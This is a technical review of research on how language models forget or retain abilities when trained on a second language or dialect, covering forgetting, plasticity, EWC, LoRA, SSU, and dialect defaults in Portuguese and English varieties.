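Models trained longer on the first language scored the same or better on the second. When the second stage included no first-language data, the models trained longest on the first language tended to lose the most of it, while those that had switched early improved at it by training on the second. A barely trained model has little first-language ability to lose and can improve by training on speech in any language, so part of this pattern would arise without any change in plasticity. Still, the loss grew with longer first-language training, whereas entrenchment predicts that it should shrink.

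First-language training did some harm, since models trained only on the second language distinguished its sounds better. But the harm was greatest when first-language training was short, which is again the opposite of what entrenchment predicts.

### When the first language stays in the mix

Two studies from 2026 kept the first language in the second stage, as a developer who uses replay would. Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, trained models of 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia. In one pair of runs, English made up 80 per cent of the text and the other two languages 10 per cent each. The model trained on all three languages throughout scored 46.6 in Dutch and 44.4 in Chinese. The model trained on 70 million tokens of English alone, and then on 10 million of each language, scored 40.8 and 40.2. The order hardly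 affected English, where the reported averages imply scores of about 48.5 and 48.7. Mixing from the start gave the higher average in all 15 such comparisons, with one run for each schedule.

This looks like the entrenchment that Constantinescu and colleagues failed to find. However, Hwang and colleagues carried the learning-rate schedule over from the first stage instead of restarting it. If the rate had fallen by then, as it does in most schedules, each update on the Dutch and Chinese text was small. The model would then have learned less from that text even if it had lost no plasticity.

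In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by holding the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. They trained GPT-2 models on 15 first languages and introduced English at the start, or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps. To measure interference, they counted the BLiMP pairs that an English-only model got right and the bilingual model got wrong. The later English began, the more closely interference followed the first language's syntactic distance from English. The rank correlation rose from 0.37, which could be chance, to 0.74.

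But models that started English later were also trained on less of it. If the two languages alternated evenly, the models that started latest got a quarter as much English as those that started earliest. A dialect added to a finished model also comes late and in small amounts, so the result may apply well to that case, but it can't show whether the late start or the small amount of data causes the harm.

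*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) criticizes studies of multilingual training, including the one by Constantinescu and colleagues, for comparing conditions that also differ in the content, domain and quality of the text. This problem weakens comparisons between languages more than comparisons of training order, because Constantinescu and colleagues used the same text in their interleaved and sequential schedules.

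### Longer pretraining makes old abilities fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 per cent worse than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall it was no better than a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

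A worse score after fine-tuning could mean that the model learned less or that it lost more. To study the cause, researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. A model learns nothing from random noise, so this damage can only be a loss of what it had already learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Lower rates reduced the damage, but sometimes the models then did worse on the new task.

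Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Let σ be the strength of the next feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Learning the feature lowers the loss by the σ² term. The 2dγ²σ term raises it, because noise in each layer passes through the weights of the other, which have to grow to carry the feature. If 2dγ² is 0.5, then in the idealised case where the bound is exact, a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, but one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04. Further pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so past a certain point it makes the disturbed model worse.

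In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the growing sensitivity to the lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. A lower rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more steeply, so moving the weights a given distance does more damage. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, this curvature, called sharpness, rises to about 2/η, so halving the rate lets it double. The evidence that large language models behave the same way is suggestive but not conclusive. The final learning rate can hardly be the whole explanation, because the small models that Springer and colleagues trained all ended at a rate of zero and still became more sensitive when trained on more tokens.

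Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of a billion parameters at several learning rates. Among models that fitted the new data equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. A developer can therefore fit the same dialect corpus equally well with more or less damage to the model's command of the standard language, depending on the learning rate.

### Loss of plasticity

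Other work finds that long training does make new material harder to learn. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, treat a model's feed-forward layers as a memory. Each layer outputs a weighted sum of stored vectors, and knowledge entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. A layer that spread its weight equally over 1,000 vectors would have an entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9, and one that spread it equally over 100 would have 4.6.

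In OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining. Kim and colleagues then trained saved versions of the models on biomedical abstracts, with 130 paragraphs of invented facts inserted ten times each. Later versions learned fewer of the invented facts and forgot more of their old abilities. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96, though almost anything that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate with both. Boosting the least active half of the vectors in the final model was a better test, and it improved both learning and retention. The boosted model still did worse than versions from halfway through pretraining, which gave the best results overall.

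Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity separately from forgetting. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

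At first, training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn for most of the models, but later it made Vietnamese harder to learn. This change came after one cycle for the two smallest models and after seven for the model with 83 million parameters. It also happened when three of the smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages can't be the only cause. The effect was small, and differences between the languages often hid it. For example, models learned Vietnamese better straight after English than straight after Japanese.

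The turning point followed the rule

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion parameters this gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion. Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion, would be past its turning point, if a curve fitted to models no more than a twenty-fifth of its size holds that far.

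Training settings matter as well as training length. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Models with more than the usual amount did better after fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and some did so despite predicting their pretraining text worse. Two models of the same size, pretrained on the same corpus, can therefore differ in how well they later learn a dialect.

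### Learning the new and keeping the old

These studies seem to conflict because "harder to fine-tune" can refer to either of two predictions of entrenchment, that the new material may be harder to learn or that the old material may be easier to damage.

| Study | What increased | Learning the new | Keeping the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinescu and colleagues | Passes over each language, from 6 to 48 | No harder | Large loss at both lengths |
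| Koga and colleagues | Steps in the first language | No harder, often easier | Greater loss |
| Springer and colleagues | Pretraining of OLMo-1B | Worse for instructions; still improving for images | Greater loss |
| Kim and colleagues | Pretraining of OLMo-1B and 7B | Fewer new facts | Greater loss |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | Cycles through eight languages | Slightly slower in the end | Not measured |

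Longer training did not protect old abilities in any of these experiments, and in three of them it caused more of those abilities to be lost. So if a standard language persists in a dialect model, entrenchment is a poor explanation.

The evidence that new material becomes harder to learn is mixed, and it comes from models trained on far more tokens per parameter than the GPT-2 model of Constantinescu and colleagues. That model was trained on about 26 tokens per parameter in the first language, or 210 in the longer version, by repeating the same 600 million tokens. OLMo-1B's results after fine-tuning began to fall once it had been trained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model that showed no such fall had been trained on about 430.

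Some of the apparent difficulty in learning a new task may arise because fine-tuning damages the pretrained abilities a model uses to follow instructions, which also lowers its score on the new task. Kim and colleagues' results with invented facts are better evidence of difficulty in learning, because they depend less on what the model knew before. But those results are hard to reconcile with Rofin and colleagues' view that overtrained models are more prone to learn new features as well as to forget old ones. The disagreement remains open because Kim and colleagues measured recall of facts, while Rofin and colleagues mainly measured changes to what the model had already learned.

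### From balanced pairs to a small dialect corpus

The bilingual experiments used equal amounts of text in both languages, or at most a few times more of one than the other. The Québec French corpus is tiny compared with a large pretraining run. GPT-2 forgot nearly all its English when the second stage was as long as the first, and a dialect corpus gives a large model far less training in which to forget. The finding that late exposure does no harm also may not apply to a dialect corpus, because the bilingual models had plenty of text in which to catch up.

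A dialect is also much closer to its standard than German is to English. Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on a wider range of languages before English, with 100 million tokens of each. Related languages helped the models predict English text, but only a little. Grammar scores varied almost at random, and training on the programming language Java helped more than training on most human languages. A different corpus of English helped most, and a dialect would presumably help less than that but more than German.

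The similarity between the two languages had a clearer effect with EWC, which limits how much a model can learn from the second language. Constantinescu and colleagues suspect that similarity helps early in training and that long training then removes the difference. Training on a small dialect corpus would end during that early phase, so the dialect's similarity to the standard language could matter much more than similarity did in their experiments.

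Finally, the tests measure ability and leave the default open, because none of these small bilingual models answers users.

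## What training on a smaller language does to the larger one

Developers who continue a model's pretraining on a smaller language usually keep some English in the data, mainly to protect the model's English. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, found that the English also helps the model use the new language. They trained Llama 2 7B on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, once without English and once with English as a fifth of the mixture. Both versions predicted unseen Basque text about equally well. Their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) fell from 23.64 to 3.58 without English and 3.35 with it. But on multiple-choice questions in Basque, where guessing scores about 26 per cent, the model trained without English scored 28.9 per cent and the model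 trained with it scored 34.1 per cent.

A model can fail such a test because it doesn't know the answer, or because it can't work out from the examples in the prompt what kind of answer to give. Working out the task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. To test it separately, Elhady and colleagues built Copain, a set of 1,050 puzzles with no words in them. The prompt shows a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one of its items, such as the largest, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new list. Llama 2 7B scored 44.7 per cent before the extra training, 43.4 after training on Basque with English, and 20.1 after training on Basque alone. Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31, so the model trained on Basque alone probably often gave an answer that was not in the list.

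In the run without English, the Copain score fell almost to zero in the first few of 10,000 training steps, then recovered slowly and only in part. The weights moved further in the first ten steps of that run than in the whole of the run with English. The two runs' scores on Basque questions separated only after about 3,000 steps. Perplexity on unseen Basque text showed no sign of the damage at any point, but the perplexity of the answers to the questions rose sharply in the first few steps without English.

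### How much English the training needs

English seems to matter mostly at the start. When Elhady and colleagues included it for only the first 1,000 steps, the model scored 35.1 on the Basque questions and 42.9 on Copain, about the same as with English throughout. They got similar scores (34.9 and 42.7) with no English at all by averaging the weights after every step:

θ_t = 0.92·θ_(t−1) + 0.08·θ′_t,

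where θ′_t is the result of the ordinary update and θ_t is what the model keeps. They conclude that English helps by limiting how far the weights move.

The averaging result is puzzling, though. Taken literally, the formula shrinks every update to 8 per cent of its size, which is nearly the same as cutting the learning rate tenfold. Elhady and colleagues also tried that cut, and it left Copain at 29.4 and Basque perplexity at 8.3. The published description of the averaging is probably incomplete.

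Including English in the training data did not always preserve the model's earlier abilities, either. After training on Arabic or Indonesian with English, Llama 2 7B scored 32.6 and 30.8 on Copain, about what random guessing would give. Llama 3.1 8B, which was already fairly good at Basque, scored about 41 to 42 whether or not its training included English. A dialect of a well-covered language is probably closer to the Llama 3.1 case, because the new text differs less from what the model has already learned.

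*Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* shows the same link between general ability and the new language. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a tenth of a Lithuanian web corpus. After ordinary training, its accuracy fell on English benchmarks and often on the Lithuanian versions too. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, it kept its English accuracy on all seven benchmarks and improved on five in Lithuanian. The researchers used data from one of the seven, MMLU, to decide which weights were important, so that result is less independent than the others. They work for Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company that funded the study.

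### The Québec scores task by task

The Québec French models were trained without replay, and only Llama-3.2-1B's average score on general French fell. Khan and colleagues conclude that dialect training works if the model is large enough to learn from new text without losing what it learned earlier. The gains look less certain in the individual scores than in the averages.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.44 at choosing the correct sentence from a pair before training, and its score was the same after three and six passes over the corpus. A model that gave the same answer every time would also score 32.44. Almost all of Llama's 1.7-point average gain on the Québec tasks came from two tests in which the model chooses the meaning of a regional expression from ten definitions. Its score rose from 5.8 to 8.9 on one and from 10.5 to 13.7 on the other. Random guessing would score about 10 on each.

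CroissantLLM's gain of 4.5 points came from a single test of whether sentences are grammatical, on which its score rose from 27.3 to 46.2. On the other three Québec tasks it lost 0.4 points on average. Scores on the grammar test depend heavily on which answer a model favours, because always giving the rarer answer scores about 23 and always giving the more common one scores about 41.

The loss in Llama-3.2-1B is easier to believe. Its score at judging film reviews started far above the score for a constant answer and fell from 71.0 to 49.8. Even so, it is hard to tell whether the model lost French. The larger Llama started no better than a constant answer on the same test, presumably because it handled the prompt badly rather than because it understood French less well than a model an eighth of its size.

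### Model size, data and instructions

Liu and Niehues give better evidence that model size affects forgetting, because they compared models within the same family. In both Qwen2.5 and the translation-only M2M-124 family, the larger model forgot less. Forgetting also grew with the amount of new data, from very little at 12,000 sentences per language pair to a severe loss at 1.2 million. It began mainly in translation into languages absent from that data. They conclude that the risk depends on the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data.

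How a user chooses the output language also matters. M2M-124 uses a special token for each language, whereas Qwen follows an instruction in words. Liu and Niehues trained the smallest Qwen model both ways and measured translation into languages outside the training data with COMET, a neural model that scores translation quality. The average was 64.0 before training, 65.3 after training with instructions and 60.9 after training with tokens. The words of an instruction already have a meaning, but a token has little chance to acquire one if its language never appears in the new data. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure of the token to select the right language.

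Liu and Niehues tried another remedy with similarly narrow effects, adding a training objective that gives a sentence and its translation similar internal representations. In the smallest M2M-124 model, this more than reversed the loss for new pairings of languages in the training data. It did little for languages whose tokens were missing from that data.

### Source-Shielded Updates

A developer can also decide before training which weights may change. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, do this for models that already follow instructions in English, when the only available text in the new language is raw text. Their method, Source-Shielded Updates (SSU), starts by running 500 English instruction examples through the model and giving every weight a score:

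s_ij = |θ_ij| · ‖X_j‖.

A weight's score is its size multiplied by the overall strength of the input it acts on. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 10 scores 5, and a weight of 2 on an input of strength 1 scores 2.

SSU then adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix and freezes the half with the highest totals. All the weights in a column act on the same input feature, so freezing the column fixes how the layer responds to that feature. The layer's outputs can still change, because they also depend on the unfrozen columns. Finally, the model trains on the new language as usual, except that updates to frozen columns are set to zero.

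Yamaguchi and colleagues tested SSU on OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. These are the averages for the smaller model:

| Method | Loss on English chat and instruction tests | Translation into the new language | Reading comprehension in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 20.1 | 33.4 |
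| Full fine-tuning | 34.1% | 30.7 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 9.0% | 19.9 | 31.8 |
| Freezing random columns | 18.2% | 30.2 | 39.4 |
| SSU | 5.9% | 31.0 | 40.3 |

Freezing a random half of the columns halves the loss, and choosing the columns by their importance to English cuts it by a further two thirds. Freezing whole columns also works better than freezing individual weights. When Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the same share of individual weights before training on Igbo, the model's score for following precise English instructions fell from 67.5 to 45.7 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent when they froze whole columns. Scoring the weights by Fisher information, as EWC does, worked about as well as the formula above, which comes from Wanda, a method for removing unimportant weights from a model.

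Some of the loss in the other models was an unwanted shift from English towards the new language. When asked in English how to look after a wooden table, a model trained on Igbo with a random half of its matrices frozen replied in a mixture of English and Igbo. Across the five languages, 6.4 per cent of replies from models trained this way were mixed, compared with 1.0 per cent with SSU and 16.9 per cent with a method that updates the weights with the largest gradients on the new text.

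Even a small corpus can weaken a model's English. After full fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of Igbo, less than a quarter of the size of the Québec corpus, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on English chat prompts fell from 32.6 to 17.1 per cent. With SSU, it fell to 27.9 per cent. Full fine-tuning did produce better translations into Igbo, scoring 30.9 against 28.9 for SSU. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not compare SSU with replay, which they think developers could use alongside it.

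### General ability and control over formality

A model can do well on general benchmarks and still lose the ability to follow instructions about how to do the task it was just trained on. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English. They tested it on eight general benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reasoning, and checked whether it still followed requests for formal or informal wording, masculine or feminine forms, and longer or shorter translations.

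| Training | General ability | Control over translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Mixing in general and control examples | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with the control requests worded differently from the test | 60.9 | 33.7 |

EWC preserved nearly all the general ability but almost none of the control. In one example, when asked for a formal translation, the original model used "usted", the polite Spanish "you". After training, with or without EWC, the model used the informal "contigo". Estimating the important weights from examples of the control tasks did not help. Mixing those examples into the training data helped, but only when the test prompts had the same wording, which means that much of the apparent retention was memory for particular prompts.

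Scholz and colleagues suggest that training on translation puts little pressure on the weights used for mathematics or coding, but constant pressure on those that control a translation. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure how much individual weights moved. A simpler, compatible explanation is that the model saw a million translations with no request about style and learned to ignore such requests. If either explanation is right, EWC could leave a dialect model's arithmetic intact but do little for its ability to choose between dialect and standard, because that choice is more like choosing a level of formality than doing arithmetic.

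### Whether LoRA prevents forgetting

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so developers often expect it to protect old abilities, and in the Basque experiment it did. Elhady and colleagues found that a LoRA model trained on Basque alone scored 39.6 on Copain, nearly twice the score with full fine-tuning, but only 28.0 on the Basque questions, hardly better than before training. In the SSU experiments, AdaLoRA also protected English well but did not improve translation into the new languages. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, describes this pattern.

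Two papers from 2026 also report little forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in encoders, models that represent text instead of generating it. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* tested adapters for NLLB-200, a translation model covering 200 languages, on languages the adapters had not been trained on. In 39 tests of adapters trained by reinforcement learning, the average change was a gain of 0.34 points and the largest loss was 0.16. However, that paper compares dataset sizes only up to 1,000 sentences, and Liu and Niehues found little forgetting even at 12,000 per language pair.

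*Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) reports the opposite result for speech recognition. The researchers trained Whisper, a speech model, on Nafsan and then on Lelepa. With full fine-tuning, the error rate on Nafsan stayed at about 46 per cent, but the model barely learned Lelepa, with an error rate of 83.7 per cent. LoRA reduced the Lelepa error rate to 68.6 per cent but caused severe forgetting of Nafsan. Whisper's original weights probably held little Nafsan. If the first round of training stored it in the adapter, freezing the original weights could not have protected it from the second round. A standard language learned in pretraining is safer because it is stored in the original weights.

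The Spanish experiment suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. Scholz and colleagues found that LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning in translation quality (86.9 against 87.0 on COMET) and lost half as much general ability (5.5 points against 11.0). But the two methods scored about the same for control over translation (33.2 for LoRA, 32.3 for full fine-tuning). LoRA may protect abilities far from the training task but do little for those close to it. That would explain why Liu and Niehues, who measured forgetting in other translation directions, saw no benefit. Their own explanation is that translation requires only a small change to the model. This fits the Spanish results less well, because translation training considerably damaged general ability there and LoRA reduced the damage.

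The placement and type of adapter may also matter. *PATMT2* (2026), a study of patent translation, found that retention of other languages depends on whether the adapters go on only the attention layers or on all the linear layers. In *Which LoRA?*, Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga (2026) compared LoRA with four variants and found no significant difference in how well Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another in Urdu, Swahili and Hindi. VeRA, the variant with the fewest trainable parameters, did worst in English. The researchers suspect that VeRA preserves earlier knowledge less well. But the models had also trained on the task in English, so VeRA's lower English score may instead mean that it learned the task less well.

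### Reasoning in Greek

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they have a default language for that reasoning, separate from their default for the answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on 118,092 mostly Greek examples, about half of which included written-out reasoning. Both work for Sophea AI, an Athens company, and were testing its own releases.

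The researchers counted a chain of reasoning as Greek if at least 90 per cent of its letters were Greek. Before training, none of 1,000 chains about questions in Greek met that threshold, and most were a mixture built around English phrases. After supervised fine-tuning, between 97.4 and 98.1 per cent met it, depending on the model. The models still reasoned in English when the question was in English.

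An earlier recipe had trained Alibaba's Qwen model to reason only in Greek. That version also used English for English questions, but when told to reason in English about a Greek question, it failed to do so all 1,000 times. Adding the English originals of the training examples raised compliance to 44.8 per cent. The corresponding figure was 62.5 per cent for OpenAI's model and zero for both NVIDIA models. As with formality in Spanish, training reduced the user's control over the ability to reason in English more than it reduced the ability itself.

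Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models forgot almost nothing. On general tests that require no written answer, scores stayed roughly flat for two of the three model families, while the OpenAI model lost 3.2 points in Greek. A 3.0-point loss in commonsense reasoning appeared in all 12 fine-tuned versions they examined, but became a 1.7-point gain when they asked for only the letter of the answer.

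On their main Greek benchmark, however, all four releases scored below their own base models in mathematics, commonsense and logic. The Qwen model's overall score fell from 80.6 to 73.7, partly because it left out the required final line in 24 per cent of its answers. Among answers that included the line, its mathematics score was 95.8, against 96.0 for the base model, but its commonsense score was still four points lower. Later reinforcement learning cut the share of answers missing the line to 2.5 per cent and preserved the Greek reasoning.

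### Which differences are larger than training noise

The researchers attribute much of the remaining loss to chance, because scores varied widely between training runs that should have been nearly identical. They trained one version of the Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions, a range of 7.7 points. All three reasoned in Greek, but the worst left out the final answer line 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others.

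The standard deviation of these scores is 4.4 points. The difference between two single runs is noisier still, with a standard deviation of √2 × 4.4, or 6.2, so gaps of up to about 12 points would be unremarkable. To detect a true difference Δ reliably, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each condition needs about

n = 2·((1.96 + 1.28)·4.4/Δ)²

runs. For a difference of 6.3 points that comes to 11. But the estimate of 4.4 is itself very uncertain, since with three runs the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

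Noise also varies from one test to another. Wijewardhana and colleagues repeated their runs with three seeds, and the reported spread was usually below one point in English but often between one and three in the other languages, and once 5.9. A difference of 7.7 points is therefore not a reliable cutoff for separating real effects from noise. Checking whether a difference recurs in separate training runs is more useful.

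| Difference | Size | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Copain after Basque, with and without English | 23.3 points | Same direction in all six comparisons across models and languages |
| Basque questions, with and without English | 5.3 points | Same direction in all six, by 0.9 to 7.3 points |
| Loss on English chat tests, full fine-tuning and SSU | 34.1% and 5.9% | Averages over five languages; similar in the 13B model |
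| General ability after Spanish training, with and without EWC | 9.3 points | 7.6 points for Arabic |
| Control over translation, before and after standard fine-tuning | 38.8 points | 37.8 points for Arabic |
| Reasoning in Greek, before and after fine-tuning | 0 and about 98% | All four models, and all three seeds |
| Reading in the new language, SSU and full fine-tuning | 1.0 point | Reversed in the 13B model |
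| Québec tasks, Llama-3.1-8B before and after training | 1.7 points | No repeated runs reported |

SSU's advantage over full fine-tuning in English is therefore reliable, but its small advantage in the new languages and the Québec gain could both be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the losses on the main Greek benchmark, because it should have raised some of the scores, and all four models scored lower in all three subjects.

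Repeated training runs can also establish a moderate difference that a single pair of runs could not. Across 15 runs of the Greek Qwen model, those that used only examples with reasoning averaged 73.6, and those that went on to train on ordinary conversation averaged 66.7. If the runs were otherwise comparable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the two groups also differed in their mix of corpus versions.

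## Whether models write in a dialect after being trained on it

The Québec French tests didn't show which variety of French a model uses by default when it replies to a user. To measure this, researchers need questions that speakers of either variety could have asked and that don't specify which to answer in.

In *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models answered in European or Brazilian Portuguese. The two varieties differ in grammar, forms of address and vocabulary (a bus is an *autocarro* in Lisbon and an *ônibus* in São Paulo), and most Portuguese text online is Brazilian. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations, with 203 user turns in all, about everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. Each model answered them once with no instruction about variety, once with an opening instruction to use Brazilian Portuguese, and once with an opening instruction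 to use European Portuguese. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

| Model | No instruction | Told to use Brazilian | Told to use European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio-8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Gervásio-70B | 22.8 | 10.8 | 75.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 16.1 | 8.6 | 86.3 |
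| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Eighteen of the 20 models scored below 50 when they weren't told to use European Portuguese, though some of the newest and largest came close to 50. Many could write European Portuguese but didn't by default. Apertus-70B, one of the Swiss models, rose from 16.1 to 86.3 when told to use it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B reached only 47.7. Even with the instruction, models whose first answer was only partly European tended to drift towards Brazilian Portuguese over the next two turns.

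Gervásio and AMALIA were both trained for European Portuguese, with contrasting results. Gervásio-8B, a fine-tuned Llama model, scores almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B in all three conditions, while the 70-billion-parameter version moved about seven points towards European. AMALIA had European Portuguese in its pretraining as well as its fine-tuning. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that this data included an early version of a web corpus that has since reached 41 billion tokens. Ferreira and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the data and scale of pretraining are critical, but the two models differ in too many other ways to establish that, and the AMALIA project supported the benchmark. When told to use Brazilian Portuguese, AMALIA scored 34.8, further from Brazilian than any other model, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

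### Which stage of training produces dialect

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested models after each stage of training, so they can show at which stage dialect enters the output. They first continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 19.9 million tokens from 18 of the varieties in the International Corpus of English, which range from Jamaican to Hong Kong English.

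Painter and colleagues then trained the models by two routes. In the broad route, they used supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with standard English answers, then preference optimisation for dialect features in general. In the targeted route, both stages focused on a single variety, either Australian, Indian or Northern British English. To get answers in each variety, they ran standard answers through Multi-VALUE, a program that adds a dialect's grammatical features by rule. This produced between 11,800 and 18,400 pairs of answers per variety.

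Understanding and writing changed at different stages. On a test of telling British, American and generic English apart, Qwen's score rose from 56.4 to 61.3 with continued pretraining and to 64.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's rose from 38.9 to 40.6 and then to 59.3, while Gemma's fell at both stages. But Painter and colleagues found almost no Indian English words or grammar in the models' answers until the models had trained on answers in that variety. Preference optimisation then changed the writing but had only small and inconsistent effects on most tests of understanding. Painter and colleagues call this mismatch the robustness-generation gap.

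Continued pretraining did affect the models, cutting Qwen's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 70.0 to 55.9, but it didn't make them write in dialect. The choice of text may be partly responsible. The corpus is mostly formal and semi-formal text, such as legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts, where national varieties of English probably differ least. Only 1.6 million of its tokens come from Indian text.

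After targeted training, most answers still contained no dialect feature that the search could detect. It found at least one in 37.7 per cent of the answers meant to be Indian English, 10.0 per cent of those meant to be Northern British and 3.3 per cent of those meant to be Australian. These are minimum figures, because the search counts only clear cases.

### A reward for dialect features

Painter and colleagues compared three methods of preference optimisation. DPO learned from pairs in which the rewritten dialect answer was preferred to the standard original. With GRPO and GSPO, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the rest of the group. (GRPO weights its updates token by token, while GSPO weights whole answers.) The reward was

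R = 0.8·D + 0.1·C + 0.1·S.

C and S measure how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer, and D measures dialect. All three are first put on a common scale. Before that rescaling,

D = log(1 + Σ pᵢ),

where pᵢ is a classifier's probability that the answer contains feature i. The features come from eWAVE, an atlas of grammatical variation in English, which gave 20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. If the classifier is certain of three features and rules out all the others, D is log 4, or 1.39. A fourth feature raises it to log 5, or 1.61.

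In the targeted route, GRPO produced the highest D in all three model families, but the gain was small. For Llama, D averaged 1.54 after dialect fine-tuning and 1.60 after GRPO, equivalent to an increase from about 3.7 to 3.9 features per answer.

The independent search for dialect features gave a different ranking. Llama produced 1.51 features per thousand tokens after fine-tuning, 1.24 after GRPO and 1.77 after DPO, the method with the lowest D. For Qwen the figures were 2.34, 0.87 and 2.32. In Gemma all three methods reduced the number of features, and GSPO reduced it the most.

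Painter and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the atlas's purpose. It records which features occur in a variety, whether or not listeners associate them with it, and several varieties share many features. The formula may add to the mismatch, because 30 features with a probability of 0.1 each contribute as much as three that are certain. GRPO could therefore raise D by making many features seem slightly more likely, without producing any that a reader would notice. The classifier was also trained on sentences rewritten by Multi-VALUE, so it may favour patterns the program produces over those speakers use.

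Two annotators for each variety compared the Llama models' answers to 25 casual prompts. Leaving out ties, they judged the model fine-tuned on dialect more dialectal than an ordinary instruction-tuned model in 84 per cent of comparisons for Indian English and 87 per cent for Northern British, but only 48 per cent for Australian. Adding GRPO did not consistently improve on this. Annotators judged the model trained with GRPO more dialectal than the one that was only fine-tuned in 55 per cent of comparisons for Indian English, 38 per cent for Northern British and 46 per cent for Australian, and they called many of the pairs ties.

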